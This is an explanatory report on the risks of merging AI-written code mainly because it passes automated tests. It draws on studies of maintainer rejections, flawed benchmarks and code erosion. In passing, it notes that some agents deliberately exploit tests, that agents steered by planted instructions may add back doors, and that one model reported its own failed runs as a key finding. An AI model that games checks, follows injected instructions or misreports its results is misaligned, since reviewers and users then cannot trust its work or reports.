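# Accepting AI-generated code because it passes the tests: the risk to organizations and how to manage it

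## How a code change is accepted and what coding agents altered

Code acceptance is how an organization decides whether to add a change to its software product. Most teams keep their code in a shared repository, which stores every file and a history of who changed it, and they don't let anyone edit the main copy directly. A programmer proposes a change, automated tests run against it, a colleague reads it, and then it is added to the main copy. This process developed when people wrote the code. Since 2025, a fast-growing share of proposed changes has come from coding agents, AI systems that read a codebase, edit it, run commands and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. Where human reviewers can't keep up, passing tests can become the main or only evidence for accepting a change.

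### From request to release

Suppose an online shop charges for shipping twice when an order ships in two parcels. Customer service files a request to fix it. A programmer finds the function that adds up the shipping cost, edits it in a private copy of the code, and opens a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change that others can check before it joins the shared codebase. It includes a description and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, called the diff.

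Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the software and runs automated checks each time someone submits a change. A team can make some of these checks mandatory, so that the hosting platform (GitHub, for instance) blocks the change until they pass. Passing checks appear in green. The team can also require human approval, which a colleague gives by reading the diff and clicking a button. Merging then adds the change to the shared codebase. Release is a separate step that sends the merged code to servers or customers' machines. It can happen minutes or months after the merge, depending on the firm, and the customer with two parcels is still charged twice until it does.

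An organization's acceptance bar is the evidence it requires before it merges or releases a change. Formally, the bar often consists of passing automated checks and a reviewer's approval.

How much the green check is worth depends on which tests stand behind it. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, sort tests with the V-Model, an older scheme from systems engineering that pairs each level of design work with the kind of test that checks it:

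| Kind of test | What it checks | In the shipping example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The logic inside one module | The cost function returns a single charge for an order in two parcels |
| Integration | The boundary between components | The checkout and the payment service agree on the amount |
| System | The behavior of the whole product | A script places a two-parcel order in a full copy of the shop and reads the receipt |
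| Acceptance | The original requirement | Customer service confirms that the fault they complained about is gone |

Unit tests take little effort to write and run quickly, so suites tend to have many of them. Acceptance tests in this sense often need a person, and a CI run may include none. CI shows the same green check whether all four kinds of test ran and passed or only the unit tests did.

Teams relied on the automated tests mainly to catch regressions, which are things that worked until a later change broke them. Whoever fixes the shipping bug adds a test for two-parcel orders, and that test stays in the suite so that the bug can't come back unnoticed. A suite that grows this way mostly checks for faults that somebody has already thought of.

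The human reader checked what the tests did not: whether the change did what customer service had asked for, whether the fix belonged in this function or the shop's whole notion of an "order" was wrong, and whether the change had opened a hole that an attacker could use. Review also spread knowledge, since afterwards two people understood how shipping costs worked, which helps when one of them leaves. Release gave the team one more chance to notice trouble, by watching how the change behaved with real customers.

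None of this worked perfectly. Reading code is slow, and Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that reviewers for large codebases were already scarce before agents added more code to review. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to reorganizing the software development life cycle around the company's Claude models, says that under the older routine the quality of a review varied with the reviewer's workload. But the number of changes was limited because people had to type them.

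### What agents changed

From the outside, the sequence looks the same when an agent takes part. In a GitHub example from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a maintainer assigns a reported problem to the Copilot agent, which writes a patch and opens a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer comments, and the agent responds with another edit.

Coding agents have changed the economics, though. Harjot Gill, who runs the AI code-review vendor CodeRabbit, says in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) that product managers used to prune the list of requests before anyone wrote code, because engineering time was expensive. He argues that this first gate is gone and review is the only one left. Gill has a commercial interest in saying so, but his point about cost seems right, since teams rarely spent a week building a feature on a whim.

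Coding agents have also changed how the author of a change uses tests. In its playbook, Anthropic tells teams to give Claude a way to check its own work, such as a test suite it can run, and to let it iterate until the check passes, so that an engineer sees only work that has passed. Some teams go further and use a command that repeatedly works through failing checks and unresolved review comments until all checks pass and the pull request needs only human approval.

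This is sensible engineering, since few reviewers want to read code that doesn't build. But it changes what reviewers can learn from a passing run. Human authors also reran tests, but slowly, and they had to reason about the code between runs, so a passing change usually came with someone who could explain it. An agent works to make the tests pass and submits a change only once they do. When nearly every change arrives with passing tests, a pass no longer helps reviewers pick out the changes that need attention, and it still doesn't establish that a change is acceptable.

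Coding agents also open pull requests in large numbers. Researchers who study agent-written changes often use the AIDev dataset, in which Li and colleagues collected 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened in 116,211 repositories up to 1 August 2025. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that agents are identified by their bot accounts, by labels that their platforms add, or by metadata that point to a non-human author. Agents that leave no such trace aren't counted. A curated subset for closer study contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity).

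AIDev findings about "agents" are largely about Codex, which opened 21,799 of the curated pull requests, about 65%. Claude Code opened only 459. The pull requests date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), so they are old for this field, and they come from fairly popular open-source projects. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), which uses the same subset, warns that its findings don't cover private or legacy code, so a bank with a twenty-year-old payments system should be cautious about relying on them.

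The AIDev dataset is also small compared with current traffic. Agents opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 alone, over a hundred times AIDev's total. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) takes this number from the platform's annual report and adds that agents drafted more than 40% of all pull requests that month, up from 17% in March. The real share is probably higher, because GitHub can count only the agents it detects. Agents' pull requests also touch several files more often than others do (87% against 79%).

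Individual firms report even higher shares. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). In August 2026, Clinton reported in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude accounted for about 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, and that engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Both companies sell AI coding tools. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, has less of a stake and explains how it got its figures. In its *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, the share of new lines with an AI label rose from 18% in January 2026 to at least 82.6% in June. The June figure is a minimum because none of the changes by one of the firm's heaviest Claude Code users were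 labelled, as a setting had switched the label off.

These percentages measure different things (new code, merged code, lines with a label), so they can't be compared directly. They are also a poor measure of how much more software people get. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, raised the number of commits, or saved edits, by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. The paper attributes the gap to human bottlenecks between commit and release.

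### How a passing run becomes the acceptance bar

Code changes can get stuck in the review queue. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI tools earlier with firms that adopted them later or never, using records of 718 companies up to March 2026. Agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. Reviews then took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision, but the amount of finished work did not increase by a statistically significant amount. Reviewers were evidently still scrutinizing the changes, and work waited for their review.

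According to Anthropic's playbook, when a security team is sized for human output, either the queue builds or code ships under-reviewed. People see a growing queue every morning and complain about it, but under-reviewed code can go unnoticed for months. An organization can slide from the first outcome to the second without announcing a new policy, if a tired reviewer with thirty passing pull requests waiting gives the test results a bit more weight than last year.

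Output targets add to this pressure. In August 2025 Honeycomb's founders asked everyone at the company to aim to double their productivity within a year. Merges on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026, though Honeycomb is wary of the number and calls throughput an input, not the product. In its playbook, Anthropic proposes tracking changes merged per engineer per week and review time per pull request, which it expects to fall as tests catch what reviewers used to catch. As counterweights, it also proposes tracking the rate of rework and the rate at which changes fail in production. A manager who watches only the first two measures will see an improvement whenever people read less of the code.

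Hosting platforms offer automatic merging, which merges a pull request as soon as it meets the team's conditions. When those conditions include human approval, the feature only saves someone a click. Otherwise, a change needs only to pass the CI run to be accepted, and the engineer who turned the feature on may have thought of it as a convenience.

Some firms have deliberately removed people from routine approvals. Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, had automated the approval of 19.2% of its pull requests by April 2026, and Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Honeycomb was still at zero. It explained that a company could report the same percentage as Intercom by automatically approving every change under 20 lines, but that figure would measure only rubber-stamping.

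Kerner reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev, sponsored by CodeRabbit. In the survey, 45% name review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 14% say their organization has clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. At the other organizations, the bar for accepting a change is unplanned and depends on the repository settings and the week's workload.

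AIDev offers a second, rougher indication. In its curated subset, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found a formal review on 24.2% of the pull requests, and a review or comment from any account other than the author's on 39.7%. Someone may still have read the other 60% or so. With three of the five agents (Codex, Cursor and Claude Code), the pull request appears under the name of the person who ran the agent, and that person may have read every line without leaving a record.

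Even well-run companies tend to revisit their controls after the volume of code changes has grown. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled, which prompted the company to review its quality and reliability controls, including testing and its ability to roll changes back, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

### What an organization stands to lose

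Outages are the most obvious harm. Honeycomb had about 18.5 incidents per quarter in 2024, 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. The last figure is 2.9 times the 2024 rate, with roughly 2.5 times as many pull requests, and the firm concludes that incidents grow about in line with the number of changes. It reports no spectacular failure caused by AI. These figures show only that a firm shipping far more changes at the same defect rate should expect far more incidents, not that an agent's change is much riskier than a person's. At Intercom, by contrast, downtime from breaking changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, though only after the firm invested heavily in its checks.

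The security problems Clinton lists include a growing number of ordinary vulnerabilities, poisoned third-party components, and agents that an attacker has steered with planted instructions. A regression suite will rarely catch a back door added by such an agent, because developers don't write tests for back doors they haven't thought of.

Maintenance work builds up more slowly. Honeycomb's codebase doubled in sixteen and a half months, where the previous doubling took nearly three years, and somebody has to patch, update and eventually replace all of that code. Agents may take on some of this work. Clinton says that Claude now carries out migrations across tens of thousands of lines in days, so it is not yet clear whether agents add more maintenance work than they save.

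Code that nobody understands makes every other harm worse. Only 26% of respondents to LeadDev's survey were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. When the shop's checkout fails, the engineer on call may be the first person to read the function that caused the failure.

An organization can also fail an audit even if its software has no faults, because auditors ask who approved a change and on what evidence. Before Intercom expanded automatic approval, it asked its auditors whether an AI-approved change left the same evidence trail they would expect for a human-approved one. A company that came to rely on tests without deciding to has probably never asked its auditors this, and may have approvals on record that its own staff can't vouch for.

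Liability usually follows from one of the other risks. A customer loses money or data and asks whether the supplier took reasonable care. The supplier has to answer because it chose to release the code, regardless of whether a person or an agent wrote it. If its only evidence is that the code passed the tests, the argument will be about what those tests covered.

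## Working out what a passing test run shows

A test runs the software on one chosen input and compares the result with the answer the test's author expected. The shop's new regression test might order two mugs that ship in two parcels to one address, and check that shipping is charged only once, at $6. When it passes, the shop knows that the charge for this order is correct and has some reason to think that charges for similar orders are too. Nobody has tried three parcels, a parcel that goes abroad, a voucher that covers half the shipping, or a customer who cancels one mug after the first parcel has left. No team could test every combination, so a test suite only samples what the software does. How much a pass shows depends on how the team chose the sample and on what happened to the code before it passed.

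### What a clean run proves at best

In the ideal case, every trial of a program has the same unknown probability p of failing, and the trials are independent and representative of the program's real use. The probability that n trials all pass is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate consistent with a clean run at 95% confidence. The result is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call it the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate may still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 150 wrong orders a month for a shop that takes 50,000.

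Halving the bound takes twice as many trials, so very strong claims require an impractical amount of testing. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), which deals with systems such as aircraft controls, where the target can be as low as one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if a program has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about even odds of running for the same time again without failing. This second result also applies to software that needs less reliability than an aircraft, such as an online shop, where a week without failures would, on its own, support roughly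 even odds of another.

Ordinary test suites don't meet the conditions for the rule of three. Developers pick the inputs, usually from bugs they remember, and customers send different ones. If one person who misunderstood the shipping rules writes fifty tests, they will tend to pass or fail together, so they provide much less evidence than fifty independent tests. Running the same suite again adds almost nothing, since the inputs haven't changed. The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure, but a test checks only what its author wrote it to check. The mug test passes if the total is right, even if the receipt lists the shipping charge twice. The rule also applies to one fixed program, while a busy team merges a new version every few minutes.

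A team with 4,000 passing tests can't divide three by 4,000 and report a failure rate below 0.075%. The true rate could be much higher. It could also be lower, because good testers look for awkward cases (an empty basket, an order placed on 29 February) that break more often than a typical order does, and the formula doesn't account for this. Teams need some other way to judge a suite, such as mutation testing, in which they plant small faults and count how many the tests catch.

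### What retrying does to a pass

Coding agents make another assumption less reliable, because they edit the code until the tests pass. In a made-up example, a firm gives an agent 1,000 tasks. The agent can do 800 of them, and each attempt at those has a 90% chance of being correct and passing. If an attempt fails the tests, the agent tries again. On the other 200 tasks, the agent can produce only wrong changes, each with a 10% chance of passing the tests. A change that passes every test but is wrong or unacceptable is a false pass.

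With one attempt per task, 720 correct changes pass and so do 20 wrong ones, which makes 2.7% of the passing changes false passes. If the agent may make up to k attempts, the tests let through 200 × (1 − 0.9^k) wrong changes:

| Attempts allowed | Correct changes that pass | Wrong changes that pass | False passes as a share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 792 | 38 | 4.6% |
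| 3 | 799 | 54 | 6.4% |
| 5 | 800 | 82 | 9.3% |
| 10 | 800 | 130 | 14.0% |

The tests and the agent are the same in every row. Ten attempts yield 80 more correct changes than one, but also 110 more wrong ones. Nearly all the additional correct changes come from the second attempt. About 99% of changes that first pass on the fourth attempt or later are false passes, so a reviewer who knew the number of attempts would know which changes to check most closely. The pull request often doesn't show that number, because the agent made its earlier attempts in its own workspace.

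Real attempts aren't independent, so the real numbers could be higher or lower. A failure message may lead the agent to the actual fault, in which case a late pass can be good. It may also lead the agent to satisfy only the comparison that failed, and some agents deliberately exploit the tests, which would raise the 10% considerably. The example shows only the direction of the effect when some tasks are beyond the agent. How often real passing changes are unacceptable has to be measured.

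### What maintainers rejected after the tests had passed

Such measurements are rare because someone who knows the project has to read the passing changes one by one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid open-source maintainers to do this. Maintainers decide which changes their projects merge. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of 500 problems from 12 Python projects. Each problem is a real issue, since fixed, and an agent counts as solving it if its own fix passes the tests.

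Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests for 95 issues. The patches came from five models, the oldest a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked in GitHub as they normally would and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch, though it concedes that they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

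Reviewers disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so if the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the share of attempts that passed the tests was still 24.2 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would merge (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. Both gaps are calculated over all attempts, including those that failed the tests. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

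The maintainers gave one main reason for rejecting each patch: it didn't fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for example, it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions). The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing patches with faults in their core function. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many problems where patches had previously failed, but the code was of poor quality. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. A firm that upgrades its agent and sees a higher pass rate can't tell from that rate which of these changes has occurred.

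The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points at scikit-learn to 23.3 at Sphinx and 43.1 at pytest. A single maintainer judged all the pytest patches, so it's impossible to tell whether the gap there reflects the project's standards or that maintainer's own. Because the 24-point figure is an average over a wide range, a firm shouldn't use it as an estimate for its own code.

METR also looked at whether the gap is growing. Maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. At scikit-learn, the trend went the other way. METR calls this weak evidence, and it is probably best ignored.

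Some of the study's limits make the agents look better than they are, and others make them look worse. At METR's request, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the agents. The maintainers had no CI results, because the old versions of the code no longer ran in CI, so they relied on METR telling them that the patches had passed. If they recognized some of the old human patches, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide. The study covers only one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old.

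Each agent also had only one attempt and no reviewer's comments to respond to, whereas human contributors normally revise their work. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of mergeable work, and suggests that better prompting might fix much of the problem. This limitation matters a lot for forecasting what AI can do, but less for designing an acceptance process, where the designer needs to know what would have been merged if passing the tests were enough. Without a reviewer, a flawed patch that passes the tests is merged even if the agent could have fixed it after a comment.

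An earlier METR study, from August 2025, found worse results on a much smaller sample. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The model passed the original authors' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the pull requests, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged as written. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the original tests had missed. The reviewers estimated that a passing pull request needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original task had taken.

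The difference between "none" and "about half" has several likely causes. The human versions of the 2025 changes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. The 2025 reviewers also counted missing tests and documentation against the agent. They weren't the projects' maintainers, though, and four passing changes are too few to estimate a rate. Still, poor documentation, formatting and test coverage were about as common in the 2025 changes that passed as in those that failed, so passing the tests seems to have revealed almost nothing about those qualities.

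### Whether maintainers reject on taste

A skeptic could argue that maintainers reject patches for reasons that don't matter to customers, because open-source projects have their own rules. If reviewers reject a third of the patches that their own projects once merged, most of their rejections may be a matter of taste.

This objection has some merit, and METR agrees that subjective judgment plays a part in the final decision. But the adjustment already accounts for reviewers who are equally fussy about human and AI patches. METR also tried a more lenient measure. It asked the maintainers to rate, as a percentage, how close each patch was to being mergeable, and counted 80% or more as a success. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, while the agents still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests. A maintainer who only disliked the variable names would probably have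 rated a patch above 80%.

A firm can use this design to get its own figure. It would mix agent changes that passed the tests with older human changes that it merged and never regretted, remove the authors' names, and ask senior engineers to judge them all. Without the human changes, the firm would mistake its reviewers' inconsistency for faults in the agent's work.

Another way to limit the effect of reviewers' taste is to have them set their criteria before they review. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer listed what an acceptable change must do and marked each item as a blocker, which would stop a merge, or a non-blocker, such as a matter of style. A change that misses any blocker scores zero.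 Otherwise its score is the weighted share of items it satisfies.

The grading uses ordinary tests to check behavior. It also runs the tests the agent wrote on the unfixed code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the problem. It limits which files a change may touch and how large the change may be, and an AI model checks the diff for readability and conventions.

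It can be hard to tell a matter of taste from a real defect, as one of the tasks shows. A C++ project wanted all its code to print warnings through a single function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error stream. The output is identical, so no test of the output can distinguish this from the version the maintainer wanted. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a log file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, even though it looks like a quibble until somebody makes such a change.

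In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Newer models do much better. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 of the benchmark and 45.5% on the harder version 2.0, where the reference solutions touch 67% more files, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% and 42.8%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, runs in which the agent looked up the solution online also score zero.

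These scores are weighted, so 45.5% doesn't mean that a maintainer would merge 45.5% of the changes. Cognition, which also sells the coding agent Devin, keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, but this makes the benchmark hard for outsiders to check. Cognition claims 81% fewer errors than rival benchmarks, but its announcement uses that figure in one place for wrong solutions that pass and in another for both those and correct solutions that fail.

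### Code that passes today and is harder to change tomorrow

The objection about taste is weakest where no reviewer is involved. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems that grow over a total of 196 stages. At each stage the agent, which never sees the tests, gets a new requirement and has to extend the code it wrote earlier. In one problem it first writes a search tool for Python files, then adds support for two other languages, then a new kind of pattern matching, and so on. An agent that builds Python into every part of the tool at the start has a lot to rewrite later.

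Because the tests are grouped, the results show how the verdict depends on which tests a team has. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed the core tests, which cover what the requirement explicitly mentions, at 66.8% of the stages. It passed all the tests for the new requirement, including error handling and less obvious cases, at 28.1%, and passed the regression tests from earlier stages as well at 14.8%. A team with only the core tests would have accepted about two thirds of the stages, and more than three quarters of those would have failed the full suite. The regression tests make the full suite a severe standard, because one early mistake can fail every later stage. Even without them, more than half of the accepted stages would have failed the other tests for the new requirement.

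Orlanski and colleagues also measured the structure of the code, using a formula based on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. Each "if" adds one. A function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Structural erosion, as they call it, is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. If a program has one function of 100 lines and complexity 16, and three functions of 25 lines and complexity 4, the large function weighs 160 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 160/220, or 73%. Code from several of the models averaged about that much erosion.

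Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose during 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python repositories. When agents were instructed to write clean code, their code started out better, but its quality then declined at the same rate, and the share of correct solutions fell slightly.

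Whether erosion costs an organization money is less certain. The cost per stage rose 2.2-fold from the first stage to the last, and the core pass rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. The agents may have been struggling with their own earlier code, or the later stages may have been harder. The newest model in the study is GPT-5.5, so current agents may keep their code better organized. The study does show that two programs can pass the same tests and differ greatly in how tangled their code is.

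Test results and code quality also diverge in other benchmarks. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), models that had to refactor code (reorganize it without changing what it does) scored far lower on criteria taken from professional code review than on tests. This gap is to be expected, because a regression suite also passes if the agent leaves the code unchanged. *APEX-SWE* (2026) found mismatches in both directions. Some models passed with fragile code, while on tasks that connect several services, Kimi K2 Instruct scored 75.0% for quality but passed only 18.3% of the time.

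### When the tests themselves are wrong

A failing run can mislead too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned the benchmark, which it had helped create and METR had used. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing those that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each. The tests or the problem description had serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems.

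The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In a problem from the pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. A problem from the sympy project describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Overall, 59.4% of the audited problems were flawed, but that isn't the rate for the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only problems that were difficult for a strong model. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

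Flaws like these make tests reject correct code. That is less safe than it sounds when an agent keeps trying until it passes, because the agent has to abandon a correct fix for whatever the test accepts. The flaws also affect METR's study, which assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this on 27 issues and found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, but it hadn't picked the issues at random. If such cases are more common among hard problems, the true gap between tests and maintainers is somewhat smaller than 24 points, but the finding that maintainers turned down many of the passing patches would stand.

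OpenAI's other complaint is contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems and their solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of original fixes. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026. It therefore failed only 25 problems and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Skill and lucky guesses may explain some of these passes, but memory of the original fixes is an obvious possible explanation. Models are less likely to have seen a firm's private code in training, though an agent that can read the repository's history may find an old fix there.

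OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. It estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI's AI-assisted review classed this as the main problem for 4.1% of all tasks, and human engineers did so for 9.4%.

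These percentages are far below METR's "roughly half", but they measure something narrower. OpenAI was looking for gaps in the tests, and only in tasks that an automated filter had already flagged, whereas METR's maintainers judged whole patches and could object to anything. OpenAI says the tests are strict partly because people wrote them to validate one specific change, not as a general standard for every possible solution. Most firms' regression tests, including the one for the two mugs, are also written to validate one specific change.

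### Newer models and real work

Most of this evidence concerns models that firms have since replaced, and current ones probably produce fewer unacceptable changes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) graded seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on changes to codebases they had never seen. About one run in ten lost credit for breaking the kind of rule a maintainer would enforce. That rate is encouraging next to METR's result, but the two aren't comparable because a run can also lose points elsewhere in the grading. The strongest models lost the most credit to these rules, perhaps only because they had earned more credit that could be deducted.

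Merge records can't establish how much coding models have improved. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found that upgrading to models that scored 5 to 18 points higher on benchmarks did not increase merging. One explanation it offers is that the older models could already do the tasks developers gave them. Developers almost always merged their own changes, so a merge showed only that the developer considered the work finished. A firm that judges its agents by the share of their changes it merges has the same problem, and the problem is worse if the firm merges changes because they pass the tests.

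The research group Epoch AI has taken a more direct approach by grading models on its own staff's work, using the standard it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. The report treats this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard.

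Only part of this work is programming, and the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that need judgment. Epoch has dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and staff now partly automate it. So the standard is achievable for some kinds of work.

In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have passed.

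## Judging whether the test suite is good enough

Test-suite adequacy is how well a set of tests detects the faults that matter. The number of tests doesn't show this, and neither does a record of passing, since a suite that checks nothing also passes every time. A team can estimate adequacy in four steps: list the behaviors that matter, measure how much of the code the tests run, plant faults to see how many the tests detect, and write new tests for the planted faults they miss. The list comes first because the second and third steps start from existing code, so they can't reveal a behavior that nobody has written code for.

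### Listing the behaviors that matter

The online shop's list might begin with charging shipping once per order and never charging for an item the customer has cancelled. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) lists some sources of further items: past faults, user requirements, technical constraints, regulations, and whatever worries the engineers or their managers. The team then names, beside each item, a test that would fail if the behavior broke. Any item without a test is a gap, which the team can find without special tools.

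The hardest items to list are the unwritten rules that everyone on the team knows. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls behavior that breaks such a rule a "logic bug" and explains that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, nothing crashes if the shop refunds an order twice. A new engineer or a coding agent can break the rule without knowing it exists.

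### What coverage shows

Coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests. Suppose the shop takes 10% off orders of $100 or more:

```
def price_to_pay(total):
    if total >= 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

Line coverage is the percentage of lines that the tests run. A single test with a $150 order runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is the percentage of possible decision outcomes that the tests reach. The $150 order takes only the "yes" branch, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding a test with a $50 order raises it to 100%.

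Condition coverage matters when a decision has several parts. If only members get the discount, the decision becomes `member and total >= 100`. Basic condition coverage requires each part to be true in one test and false in another. A member's order of $50 and a non-member's order of $150 meet this requirement, but neither gets a discount, so the discount line never runs. Modified condition/decision coverage, which aviation standards require for critical software, also requires the tests to show that each part can change the outcome on its own. Here that takes a third test, a member's order of $150.

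Low coverage shows that a test suite has gaps. If no test runs the refund code, for example, no test can detect a fault in it. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the suite is good enough, because a coverage tool records only that a line ran, not whether a test checked the result. A team could delete every check of a result from its tests and keep the same coverage.

Researchers have argued for decades about how well coverage predicts fault detection. The best-known study is *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* by Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes (2014). According to *Silent Success* (2026), they measured 31,000 test suites for five Java systems and found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection among suites of the same size. Size has to be held constant because a larger suite tends to run more code and catch more faults.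 Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that teams shouldn't use coverage as a quality target.

Later results are mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one large system and a strong one in another. What the tests check seems to matter more. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports that Zhang and Mesbah found a strong correlation between the number of assertions (the comparisons a test makes) and effectiveness.

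All of those studies used tests that predate language models. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the analysis on 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 functions with known bugs, from 17 Java projects. A suite detected a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed code and failed on the buggy code. When the models worked from correct code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also tended to detect more bugs (a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model settings). Among suites from a single model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. So coverage may help a firm choose a model to write its tests, but it is a poor guide to which of that model's suites are better.

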